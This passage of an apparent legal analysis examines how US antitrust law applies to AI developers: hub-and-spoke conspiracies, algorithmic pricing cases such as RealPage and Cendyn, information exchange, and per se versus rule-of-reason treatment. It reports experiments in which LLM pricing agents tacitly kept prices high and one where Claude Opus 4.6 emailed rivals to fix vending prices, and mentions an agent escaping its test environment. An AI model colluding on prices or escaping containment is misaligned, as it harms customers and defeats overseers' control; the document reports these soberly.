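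Both hubs told each competitor what the others would do, and each competitor needed to know. That was missing in the guitar case, where the manufacturers may have given in to Guitar Center one by one. Suppose a cloud company short of electricity asks four developers to limit their training runs. If each accepts to keep its chips, there is no rim. There probably is one if each developer says it will accept only if the others do, and the cloud company then tells each one that the others have accepted.

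### Pricing software as the hub

Courts are now deciding whether software can be a hub. RealPage, the largest provider of rent-setting software to American landlords, recommends rents for individual apartments. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage private data about leases, renewals and occupancy, which it used to recommend rents to their competitors. The software also had "guardrails" that tended to push rents up, and landlords discussed pricing strategy at meetings that RealPage ran.

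RealPage settled in November 2025. Its software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. Newsday reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

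In *Closing Costs*, a critique for the American Antitrust Institute, Fisher (2026) doubted that these terms would stop landlords from sharing information and aligning rents. The government told the court in May that the terms would do so (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A July filing by the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as entered. The same court has approved the government's settlement with Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, according to Courthouse News. It also approved a $7 million settlement between nine states and another landlord (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). In a separate class action by renters, landlords have agreed to pay more than $140 million.

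Two courts reached different results in cases about Yardi, a competitor of RealPage. In Duffy v. Yardi, a federal judge in Seattle let renters proceed with their suit in December 2024. He thought landlords might have accepted Yardi's invitation to trade their private data for higher rents, much as the film distributors accepted O'Donnell's. Two months earlier, a California state court had ended a similar case in Yardi's favor because the evidence showed that Yardi's software did not use one client's confidential data to set another's rents.

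The two cases on shared pricing software that federal appeals courts have considered so far both involved hotels using software from a company called Cendyn. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests at Las Vegas hotels had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licenses with Cendyn, taken together, had raised prices. The court held that a license to use software does not restrain competition among hotels. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that gamblers like to sleep late, all of them might start charging for a later check-out, but each would still want to take guests from the others.

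The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another. Bea wrote that his analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared such data, and he left open whether a hotel restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. He also said the hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

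Three months later, the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) revived a similar case about casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The law firm advisory *Leaving Las Vegas* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes it as the first federal appeals decision to let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss. These guests did allege an agreement among the hotels. They also alleged that Cendyn's software combined the hotels' private, real-time prices and occupancy, and that each hotel knew the others were supplying data. The hotels accepted the software's recommendations 90 percent of the time, and Cendyn scored them on how often they did not accept. A former Cendyn executive had also urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

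The guests also had evidence about prices. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. The Third Circuit found this suspicious because casino-hotels have traditionally sold rooms cheaply to attract gamblers, and wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. That goes too far, because the court's own footnote cites figures showing that casinos' share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72 percent to 55 percent in those two years. If gambling was bringing in less, each hotel had its own reason to make more from rooms, although higher room prices account for part of the shift. The allegations about shared data are much stronger.

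The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, since the Las Vegas guests had given up the claim that succeeded in Atlantic City. The two appeals courts do differ in attitude, however. The trial judge in the Atlantic City case had found no clear allegation that the hotels' data were pooled, but the Third Circuit replied that guests could not be expected to explain how proprietary software works before discovery. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reads this as requiring less of plaintiffs. A case against AI developers in California, such as Buist, would follow the Ninth Circuit's approach.

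New state laws go further than either court. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. The law covers methods that use any data from competitors, even public data. It also makes a conspiracy easier to plead under the state's antitrust statute, though a federal court may apply its own pleading rules. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 is stricter but applies only to rents. It treats landlords as having made an illegal agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that collects and analyzes several landlords' data.

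### What this means for developers' own prices

Suppose four developers license the same program to price their large corporate contracts. If the program advises each developer using only that developer's own records and public prices, *Gibson* protects them, even if each knows that the others use it. The analysis changes if each uploads its confidential discounts and receives recommendations based on all four developers' discounts. A developer would be unlikely to share its discounts unless it expected to benefit from its rivals' data.

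Sharing data alone is not a price agreement. The plaintiff also needs evidence that the developers were committed to following the recommendations. The commitment doesn't have to be absolute, since price fixers often cheat. A 90 percent acceptance rate helps to show commitment, but developers could accept recommendations that often just because the advice is good. Stronger evidence would be that they accepted recommendations that would lose them money unless their rivals accepted theirs too. A rule that salespeople need special permission to offer a lower price would also help to show commitment, especially if the software company had asked for the rule.

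The plaintiff must also show that each developer knew its rivals were taking part. A developer that thinks it alone has bought a pricing tool has not agreed to anything with its competitors. Sales material that promises higher prices once everyone joins would be very damaging, because developers would learn from it that their rivals were being approached too, as the recipients of O'Donnell's letter did from its list of addressees.

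### When AI agents reach high prices without instructions

A developer could instead let its own model set its prices. In a 2024 paper, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing products in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write itself notes for later rounds, but the two could not message each other. Each agent had instructions to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

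In the simplest version of this market, a unit costs $1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about $1.47, while two sellers acting as one would charge about $1.93 and each earn about 50 percent more. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The agents usually charged well above the competitive price, and some came close to the monopoly price. When the instructions added that lower prices usually lead to more units sold, the agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price. Their notes included concerns about starting a price war.

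Later work suggests that this depends on the agents being alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, found that similar agents charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10 percent when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7 percent when one had access to more data. Adding more sellers also broke up the collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because the agents settled into leader and follower roles. Frontier developers would probably use different models with different private data, so the lower figures may be a better guide to how their agents would price. Real markets also have new products, which make rivals' reactions harder to predict.

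None of these high prices would show an agreement under present law. The agents' behavior is interdependence, and a company that tells its software to make money has not committed itself to anything with its rivals. The experiments strengthen Kaplow's criticism of the law, because customers pay more even though nobody has broken a rule. They also slightly weaken Turner's argument about remedies, because a court could order a company to remove competitors' prices from a model's inputs, whereas it could not sensibly order an executive to ignore competitors.

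Agents that can write to each other raise a different problem. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told each to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its competitors and got them to agree on $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. If human managers had made that agreement by email, it would be a simple price-fixing case.

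It is less clear how a court would rule if no person had known about the emails. The Third Circuit quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC, as saying that if something isn't OK for "a guy named Bob" to do, it probably isn't OK for an algorithm. State contract laws already allow two companies' software to form a binding contract without any person reviewing it. A court could extend that idea to Section 1, or hold that the "conscious commitment" in *Monsanto* must come from a person. The first answer seems better, because otherwise companies could avoid the law by not reading their agents' emails. A manager who read the emails and kept charging the agreed price would have little defense under either answer.

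### When exchanging information is itself illegal

Competitors can also break the law by exchanging information without agreeing on a price. The exchange may be a plus factor, meaning evidence of a price agreement. But a promise to exchange information is itself an agreement, and a court can find that it restrains trade even without a price agreement.

In United States v. Container Corporation (1969), the Supreme Court held that competitors violated Section 1 by exchanging price information, even though they had not agreed to charge the same price. Eighteen companies made about 90 percent of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the Southeast. When one company asked another what it had last charged a particular customer, the other answered, expecting the same help in return. Prices were falling as new companies entered the market, but the Court found that the exchanges kept them from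 falling as far as they would have. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he doubted that the exchanges had affected prices in a market that was so easy to enter.

United States v. U.S. Gypsum (1978) made the law more flexible. Makers of wallboard had been calling each other to check customers' claims that a rival had offered a lower price. The Court said that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, and that their effect depends mainly on the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged. It singled out exchanges of current prices as especially dangerous.

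In Todd v. Exxon (2001), the federal appeals court in New York applied this approach to wages. Fourteen oil companies, which employed 80 to 90 percent of the industry's professional and technical staff, exchanged detailed surveys of what they paid and planned to pay. An employee claimed that the exchange kept salaries down, but not that the companies had agreed on what to pay. Judge Sonia Sotomayor let the case proceed under the rule of reason. She considered the exchange more suspect because the data were recent and specific, employees could not see them, and the companies met to discuss them.

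The Justice Department raised the same concerns in 2023 when it sued Agri Stats over reports that the company sold to chicken, pork and turkey processors, based on data the processors had supplied. The American Action Forum's policy paper *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* describes the allegation that Agri Stats anonymized the data so poorly that processors could identify their competitors. Agri Stats has since settled. The paper recommends clear rules on the age of data and the number of contributors, which would help because the agencies have withdrawn their old guidance.

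An exchange of information can raise prices even if no one promises anything about prices. In the repeated game described earlier, four developers undercut each other if secret discounts stay hidden for three months and a dollar of next month's profit is worth 90 cents today. If an exchange reveals discounts after two months instead, the high price lasts, because 0.9² is 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.75. But better forecasts of demand can tempt a company to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay most, according to research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker that the Third Circuit cites.

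Averages do little to hide each company's figures when there are so few companies. Suppose a survey reports that four developers gave corporate customers an average discount of 15 percent. A developer that gave 9 percent can work out that the other three averaged 17 percent. If it also knows roughly what discounts two of them gave, it can estimate the third's.

### What developers can share, from safest to riskiest

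1. **Vulnerabilities.** A method of tricking a model into helping with a cyberattack tells rivals almost nothing about price or output, and customers of every developer are safer if all of them fix it. In 2015 Congress wrote an antitrust exemption for sharing certain cybersecurity information, which Felstead thinks may already cover some research of this kind.
2. **Safety-test results.** For released models these are nearly harmless, particularly if the developers publish them. Results for an unreleased model reveal what it can do and how close it is to release.
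3. **Incident reports.** A report that an agent escaped from its test environment is useful to every developer. The risk is in the surrounding details, such as how long the repairs will delay the next model. The developer can usually leave these out.
4. **Release dates.** A developer that learns that its rivals will release nothing before June has less reason to hurry. There are few safety reasons to share a private date with a competitor, though a developer might have to tell one that is helping to test the model.
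5. **Compute plans.** These reveal how much a developer will be able to train and sell a year or more ahead, long before any release date is set. They would also let rivals check whether everyone was keeping to a compute cap.
6. **Prices.** Future prices and confidential discounts have no safety use at all, and exchanging them would invite an inference of price fixing.

The details included in an exchange matter as well as its subject. A vulnerability report that identifies the customer who found the problem and gives the renewal date of that customer's contract also shares commercial information.

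### Joint tests, alliances and shared evaluators

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results at the same time. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They looked for problems such as flattery, made-up facts and willingness to help with misuse. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test the underlying model.

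This exchange carried about as little antitrust risk as one between close competitors can. The models were already on sale, so neither company learned a release date from the tests, and customers could read the findings too. The exchange probably increased competition, because buyers could compare the two companies' products on safety. As Felstead notes, a joint test of unreleased models would be riskier. It would also be more useful, because a developer can still fix an unreleased model before it hurts anyone. The companies could reduce the risk by sending results only to safety staff who have no say over launches, and by testing an early version that doesn't reveal the schedule.

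The Frontier Model Forum is a more permanent channel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the forum announced that they had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. These subjects are mostly near the safe end of the list, but "capabilities" could include what an unreleased model can do. Under *American Needle*, the forum's nonprofit status would not protect its members from Section 1. Keeping minutes, limiting discussion to a written list of topics and having a lawyer at meetings would help members show that they had discussed only safety.

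An alliance can also harm competition by leaving companies out. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, exclusive access to the Claude Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Singh argues in an article for the antitrust website ProMarket that this consortium could violate Section 1. Its members share technical information privately, and smaller cybersecurity companies outside it cannot secure their products as early as a member like CrowdStrike.

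The worry about a head start is reasonable, but Singh goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement could be an illegal boycott even without proof of its effects. Anthropic may generally choose its own customers, and granting access to 40 of them is not an agreement among the 40 to exclude anyone. But if CrowdStrike and other members had made their participation conditional on keeping a competitor out, the arrangement would be like the one in Toys "R" Us, with Anthropic as the hub.

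Evaluators embedded in several developers would be harder to manage. Anthropic has already committed to admitting outside evaluators, as Amodei proposed in September. If OpenAI and Google hired the same organization, its staff would know all three companies' unreleased models, and probably their schedules. That does not create a rim, meaning an agreement among the developers themselves, because each developer has a good reason to want an experienced evaluator. A law firm or an auditor may also work for competitors.

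Problems can arise if information leaks from one client to another. Suppose an evaluator tells Anthropic that OpenAI's next model has failed its tests and will be three months late, and Anthropic then spends longer on its own model. If OpenAI knew nothing about this, the evaluator has broken a confidence, but OpenAI has not agreed to anything. If both developers know that the evaluator passes on schedules and keep giving it theirs, their position is close to that of the Atlantic City hotels. Even an innocent remark could reveal a lot, for example if the evaluator says it has no staff free in March because another developer needs them all.

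An evaluator's contract could follow the RealPage settlement, which lets RealPage's models learn from old private data but bars the software from using a competitor's private data to recommend a rent. The evaluator could likewise use what it learned at OpenAI to design better tests for everyone, while keeping OpenAI's results and dates out of its advice to Google. Separate teams for each developer would make leaks less likely, but they would also make the evaluator less useful, because the person who finds a dangerous flaw at one company is the best person to look for it at the next. A sensible exception would let the evaluator warn other developers about a flaw without saying whose model had it or how long the repair would take.

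Such a contract would not protect developers that promised each other to follow the evaluator's advice on when to release. Bea's remark about hotels would then apply to them. Each developer may follow the same adviser's recommendation, but an agreement among them to follow it is a horizontal agreement, even if the adviser has no interest in the outcome.

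## The per se rule, and agreements on price

Once a plaintiff has proved that an agreement exists, the court chooses between the rule of reason, which is the default, and the per se rule, which covers only a few kinds of agreement. Those agreements are illegal regardless of how small their effects are, how weak the companies are, or how good their reasons are. The two sides therefore often fight hardest over whether the per se rule applies, because a defendant that loses that argument has few defenses left.

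The Supreme Court held in Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum (1990) that private plaintiffs must show antitrust injury even when the agreement is illegal per se. A subscriber who proves that developers fixed prices recovers nothing without also proving that someone paid more as a result.

### Price fixing

In United States v. Trenton Potteries (1927), companies that made and sold 82 percent of the country's vitreous pottery bathroom fixtures had agreed on prices. They wanted the jury to consider whether the agreement was unreasonable. The Supreme Court said that the agreement was illegal even if the prices were reasonable. It reasoned that a price that is reasonable today may be unreasonable next year, and that nothing will bring it down if the sellers have stopped competing. A court that approved the price would therefore have to keep checking it.

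The most important case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), about gasoline in the Midwest. Small refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline had to sell it quickly at almost any price, which lowered prices across the market. In 1935 and 1936, the major oil companies organized a program to buy this "distress" gasoline. They assigned each small refiner to a major company that would buy its surplus. The major companies paid the going market price and didn't agree on what to charge their own customers. The Court still found price fixing, because the purchases put a floor under market prices.

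Justice William O. Douglas rejected every defense the companies offered. They said they had only removed an abuse so that prices could return to a normal level, and Douglas replied that price fixers nearly always complain of ruinous competition. They also said that growing demand and a new law against illegally produced oil, among other things, had raised prices, but he thought it was enough that their program had contributed to the increase. Federal officials may have "winked at" the program, but only Congress could grant immunity, and it had specified how companies could get it.

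In a famous footnote, Douglas added that price fixers are guilty even if they lack the power to control prices and even if their plan fails. The law bans their agreements because of the "actual or potential threat to the central nervous system of the economy". Developers that agreed on a minimum price could not defend themselves by arguing that customers could buy from a company outside the agreement.

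Courts still apply the rule strictly. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of Akshay Aiyer, a currency trader who had coordinated prices with traders at other banks. As Felstead notes, the court said that considering his claimed procompetitive justifications "would have been legal error" unless an exception to the per se rule applied.

An agreement on credit terms can be an agreement on price. In *Catalano, Inc. v. Target Sales, Inc.* (1980), beer wholesalers in Fresno, California, had competed by offering shops up to 30 or 42 days of interest-free credit. The shops alleged that the wholesalers had secretly agreed to end this credit and demand cash. If a shop can borrow at 12 percent a year, 30 days of free credit on $1,000 of beer is worth about $10, so ending the credit raises the price by about 1 percent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such an agreement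 was price fixing, even though each wholesaler could still charge what it liked for the beer.

Agreements to keep prices low are also illegal per se. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an agreement among doctors on the maximum fees they would charge patients covered by certain insurance plans. At that stage of the case, the Court had to assume that the caps had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. It still held them illegal, by four votes to three. A common maximum rewards good and bad doctors equally, may discourage new methods, and can turn into a uniform price. Four developers that agreed to charge schools no more than $5 a month per student would have the same problem, even though each could lawfully offer that price by itself.

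### Market division, output limits and boycotts

Competitors who divide a market don't need to fix prices, because each can then set its own price without a rival. In Palmer v. BRG (1990), two companies that prepared law graduates for the bar exam agreed that one would leave Georgia to the other. The price of the Georgia course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Supreme Court found the agreement illegal on its face. Competitors can also divide a market by type of customer. Felstead gives the example of two AI laboratories agreeing that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers, to avoid duplicating work.

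Output limits are on the list because sellers who jointly sell less can charge more. The Supreme Court said in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in a passage Felstead quotes, that courts ordinarily condemn both price fixing and output limits per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. An agreement to slow AI development is harder to classify, partly because most output limits cover products the sellers already make.

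Only some group boycotts are illegal per se. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled a member, and the Court declined to apply the per se rule without evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the member needed to compete. But the Court does apply the rule when competitors together refuse to sell until they are paid more, because that is price fixing.

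The Supreme Court applied the per se rule in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) to lawyers for poor defendants, who had boycotted new cases and won a raise to $35 an hour. A lower court had wanted proof that the lawyers had market power, because their boycott was also a political protest. The Supreme Court disagreed and compared per se rules to speed limits. A driver can speed on an empty road without hurting anyone, but the police don't have to prove danger each time. The leading AI developers would be doing the same thing as the lawyers if they jointly refused federal contracts until the government paid more for their models.

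### The case for a rule that is sometimes wrong

The Court has given three main reasons for the per se rule: companies can predict what is illegal, courts avoid long trials about the economics of whole industries, and judges have seen enough price-fixing agreements to know that almost all of them are harmful. In *Maricopa*, the Court admitted that the rule strikes down some agreements that a full trial might have shown to be reasonable.

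Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 agreements of some kind are harmful, and that judges who examine an agreement in full get the answer wrong a tenth of the time. If courts condemn all 100 automatically, they make 5 mistakes. If they hold 100 full trials, they make about 10 mistakes, and the trials cost money. But if 40 of the 100 agreements are harmless, automatic condemnation leads to 40 mistakes and full trials still lead to about 10. So the per se rule is more accurate when the share of harmless agreements is smaller than the error rate of a full trial.

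This treats all mistakes as equally bad. A supporter of a pause agreement would argue that forbidding a good agreement does much more damage than allowing a bad one, which would make full trials worth having even when good agreements are rare.

Critics' best example of a harmless agreement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Topco Associates, Inc.* (1972). About 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains, averaging 6 percent of sales in their areas, set up a cooperative to buy goods under shared brand names. A chain needed annual sales of $250 million or more to run an effective store-brand program alone. Members generally received exclusive territories for the shared brands. The trial judge found that the exclusive territories helped members compete with large chains like A&P and Safeway, and that this benefit far outweighed the lost competition between members.

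The Supreme Court reversed without disputing that finding. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that courts cannot meaningfully weigh less competition in one part of the economy against more in another, and that Congress should make such choices. He thought that without per se rules, judges would "ramble through the wilds of economic theory". Justice Harry Blackmun concurred reluctantly, noting that the decision would make it easier for the big chains to grow. Chief Justice Burger dissented because the members had created the Topco brands together and divided only the sale of those brands.

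Marshall's reply works well for a price cartel, which usually has no benefits to weigh against the harm. It is much weaker for Topco, because a small chain could not have offered the product without the cooperative. Topco weakened its own argument, though, by claiming both that chains would leave if they lost their exclusive territories and that the territories had never stopped a member from opening a store. *Topco* is still good law for a plain division of markets, but later cases have given courts more room to examine restraints that are part of a real joint project.

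### Deciding whether an agreement belongs on the list

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule in Broadcast Music v. CBS (1979). Songwriters cannot track every broadcast of their songs, so thousands of them license their music through two organizations, ASCAP and BMI. Each organization sold a blanket license, which let a broadcaster play anything in its catalog for one fee. CBS pointed out that competing songwriters were jointly setting a price. The Court agreed that this was literally price fixing, but held that it was not illegal per se. Two business partners also set prices together without being considered a cartel.

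The Court asked whether the practice appeared to be one that would "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". It thought not, for several reasons:

- The blanket license gave immediate access to millions of songs, which no songwriter could offer alone, so it was partly a new product.
- ASCAP and BMI also tracked performances and enforced copyrights, and a joint license has to have a price.
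- Songwriters could still sell their own songs separately, and CBS had a real chance to buy from them.

The Court sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason, and the license survived that too.

The doctors in *Maricopa* tried to rely on this decision and failed. They had not pooled their capital or shared the risk of losses, and each still sold his or her own services. The Court said that doctors who ran a clinic together and offered complete care for a flat fee could have set that fee jointly.

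AI developers could sell something like the blanket license. For example, four of them could offer a joint subscription that sent each question to the model likely to answer it best. They would have to agree on the subscription's price, but a court would probably apply the rule of reason if each developer kept selling its own model at a price it set independently. If they also agreed to stop selling their models separately, or to charge at least as much for each model as for the joint subscription, they would lose the strongest part of their defense.

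In Leegin v. PSKS (2007), the Supreme Court said that courts should apply the per se rule to a type of restraint only after considerable experience with it, and only if they can predict with confidence that nearly every example would fail under the rule of reason. Leegin, which made women's belts and handbags, had stopped supplying a Texas shop that sold its goods at a 20 percent discount. A rule from 1911 made it illegal per se for a manufacturer to agree with shops on a minimum resale price. The Court abandoned that rule by five votes to four. Minimum resale prices sometimes help customers, for instance by funding better service in shops.

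*Leegin* concerned a vertical agreement, so a developer that requires a cloud company to resell its model for at least $10 per million tokens can expect a court to apply the rule of reason. If four developers agree with each other to impose that minimum, they can expect the per se rule, because their agreement is a price cartel carried out through resellers.

Under *Maricopa*, the newness of the AI industry would not exempt developers from the per se rule against price fixing. Doctors in that case argued that courts had little experience with antitrust in health care, and the Court answered that the rule is the same in every industry. It distinguished this from inexperience with a type of restraint, which is a good reason to hesitate before applying the per se rule. Judges are familiar with price floors, so a floor on token prices would not raise that concern. A limit on the size of training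 runs would, because the restraint itself is unfamiliar.

Companies that really merge part of their businesses may also set the merged business's prices. In Texaco v. Dagher (2006), Texaco and Shell had combined their refining and gasoline sales in the western United States into a joint company, Equilon, which sold gasoline under both brands at one price. Station owners claimed that this was price fixing. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the per se claim because Texaco and Shell no longer competed in that market and shared Equilon's profits as investors. Equilon was setting the prices of its own products, which a company may do even if it sells them under two brands.

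If two developers merged their businesses of selling model access to companies into a joint company, *Dagher* would protect that company's decision to charge one price, though the merger itself could be illegal. The protection would not cover chatbot subscriptions that the two developers kept selling separately. It also would not apply if the joint company only announced prices while each developer kept its own customers and profits.

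### Restraints that serve a larger project

Companies often limit competition as part of a useful deal that is neither a bare cartel nor a full merger. Courts call such a limit an ancillary restraint if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint activity, and they judge it under the rule of reason.

The idea comes from United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel, which Judge William Howard Taft decided in 1898. Six makers of cast-iron pipe had held secret auctions among themselves for each job. The winner submitted the real bid to the customer, and the others submitted higher ones for show. They said their prices were reasonable. Taft asked instead whether the restraint served some other, lawful contract. He refused to decide how much competition the public needs, a question he described as a "sea of doubt."

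When a baker sells his shop, for example, he may promise not to open another across the street. Without that promise the buyer might pay much less, because the baker could take his old customers with him. The promise is lawful if it goes no further than the buyer needs. The pipe makers' agreement was a naked restraint because it was not part of any such contract and its only purpose was to avoid competition.

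The Ninth Circuit, whose law governs the *Buist* case, applied the modern version of the test in Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare (2021). Aya and AMN both supplied hospitals with traveling nurses. When AMN had more requests than it could fill, it passed some to Aya, which promised not to recruit AMN's employees. The court asked two questions:

1. Was the restraint subordinate and collateral to a separate, legitimate transaction?
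2. Was it reasonably necessary to achieve that transaction's procompetitive purpose?

The court answered yes to both questions. The arrangement got more nurses to hospitals, and AMN would have been less willing to work with Aya if Aya could use the relationship to take AMN's staff. The restraint did not have to be the least restrictive one possible. A restraint that passes this test can still be illegal, but the plaintiff has to prove that it harmed competition, and Aya did not.

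Suppose two developers build a tool together for detecting dangerous behavior in models, and each promises not to hire the other's engineers on the project until it ends. That promise is probably ancillary, because neither would send its best people otherwise. A promise to charge the same price for their chatbots would not be ancillary, because the tool works just as well if the developers compete on price. A naked restraint does not become ancillary just because the developers agree to it alongside a useful research contract.

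### Four agreements on the price of AI

An agreement among developers on a minimum price per token is illegal per se. They don't have to agree on a single price, since *Socony-Vacuum* also covers agreements on a range or a level. The agreement is illegal even before the floor affects prices. If the floor is $2 per million tokens and every developer charges $10, the agreement is still a violation, though customers will have no damages until competition would have pushed the price below $2.

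Felstead considers a variation in which two laboratories agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, and says the agreement could face per se treatment. That seems too cautious. The agreement would still set a minimum price, even though the products are safer, and a court would almost certainly condemn it.

A common surcharge to fund safety research is just as unlawful. If developers agree to add a $1 monthly "safety fee" to their subscriptions, they are fixing part of the price customers pay, even if each remains free to lower its basic rate. British Airways paid a $300 million fine in the United States in 2007 after admitting to price fixing that included fuel surcharges on long-haul tickets. A promise not to undercut each other, so that everyone can afford safety research, would also fail because it is an agreement on price.

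A better way to pay for the research is for each developer to give $50 million a year to a joint laboratory and decide alone how to raise the money. That is not an agreement on price, and a court would probably treat it as an ordinary research venture. If each developer instead paid the laboratory 50 cents per million tokens sold, every sale would cost it more, and prices would tend to rise by about that amount. A court would be more suspicious of that arrangement, especially if the developers had talked about passing the cost on.

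An agreement among developers to end their free tiers would be very close to the one in *Catalano*. A free tier is a price of zero for limited use, and developers compete by making theirs more generous. They might argue that free users take up scarce compute, or that smaller companies could enter the market more easily if they didn't have to give their models away. The Court rejected the same argument about new entrants in *Catalano*. It reasoned that any successful price increase attracts new entrants, so accepting the argument would give the most protection to the cartels that raised prices most.

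The per se rule would less clearly apply to an agreement to require proof of identity for free accounts. The agreement's purpose might be to stop people from using anonymous accounts for cyberattacks, and each developer could still charge nothing for the accounts.

A shared formula for usage limits is the hardest of the four to classify, because the answer depends on what the formula does. If a $20 monthly plan allows 1,000 messages, a subscriber who uses them all pays 2 cents per message. If developers agree on a formula that cuts the limit to 800, that subscriber pays 2.5 cents per message, a 25 percent increase, even though the monthly price has not changed. Such an agreement is effectively price fixing. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized in Business Electronics v. Sharp (1988) that some horizontal agreements are price fixing even though they set no price or price level.

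But the formula might only define a common unit, so that "one message" means the same amount of computation on every service. Each developer would still choose its own limit, and customers could compare plans more easily. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. The developers could not be sure, because *Catalano* also says an agreement on how to quote prices "may be unlawful".

### What a price agreement could cost

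Suppose that developers fix the price of a monthly plan at $20, and that $1 of that, or 5 percent, is an overcharge. With 10 million subscribers, the overcharge is $120 million a year. Treble damages come to $360 million a year, or $1.44 billion over four years, and each developer is liable for the full amount.

Customers can be overcharged even if the price doesn't rise. If the plan costs $20 before and after the agreement, but competition would have brought it down to $19, subscribers have still lost $1 a month. This matters for AI because the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen quickly. An economist would have to estimate the price under competition. The estimate cannot be a guess, but it can be rough, because the Supreme Court held in Bigelow v. RKO (1946) that a wrongdoer bears the risk of uncertainty that its own conduct created.

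Many of the customers who pay the minimum price per token are companies that build products on the model. Under federal law, generally only direct buyers can recover an overcharge. A company that runs a tutoring app could recover three times what it overpaid for tokens, even if it had passed the whole increase on to its students. The students would have to sue under state law, which in California and many other states lets indirect buyers recover.

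## The rule of reason, worked through on compute contracts

Few contracts for compute are illegal per se. When a developer promises to use only one cloud company, or two developers share the cost of a data center, a court applies the rule of reason, and the defendant usually wins.

### The steps

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in Ohio v. American Express (2018) and used it again in NCAA v. Alston (2021). The two sides take turns:

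1. The plaintiff proves that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The defendant then offers a procompetitive justification, such as a better product or lower costs.
3. The plaintiff then shows that the defendant could reasonably have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

Some courts add a fourth step, in which they weigh the harm against the benefit. In Epic Games v. Apple (2023), the Ninth Circuit told trial judges to do this when the plaintiff fails at the third step. The court doubted that the extra step was wise and expected it to seldom change the result.

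The plaintiffs in *Alston* got through all three steps. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, limited what its member colleges could give their athletes. The athletes proved that the colleges, which were effectively the only buyers of their labor, paid them less than they would have earned if the colleges had competed for them. The NCAA answered that fans like college sports partly because the players are not professionals. The trial judge accepted some of this, but found that colleges could offer more education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships, without losing fans. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ruling. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that a defendant does not have to use the least restrictive means imaginable.

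The plaintiffs in *American Express* failed at the first step. The company's contracts barred shops from encouraging customers to use cards that charged shops less, and it had repeatedly raised its own fees to shops. The Court held, five to four, that the higher fees were not enough. Because a card network sells each transaction to a shop and a shopper at once, the plaintiffs had to prove harm to the two groups taken together. American Express had spent part of the fee increase on rewards for cardholders, and card use was growing. A chatbot that charges shops for sales made during a conversation might get the same treatment. One that only shows ads probably would not, because the Court excluded newspapers from this rule.

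Most plaintiffs fail at the first step. Gorsuch cited a count of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 in which courts had decided 809 of 897, or 90 percent, on the ground that the plaintiff had not shown a substantial harm to competition. The count leaves out cases that settled, so it somewhat overstates how poor plaintiffs' chances are.

### Showing harm, and defining a market

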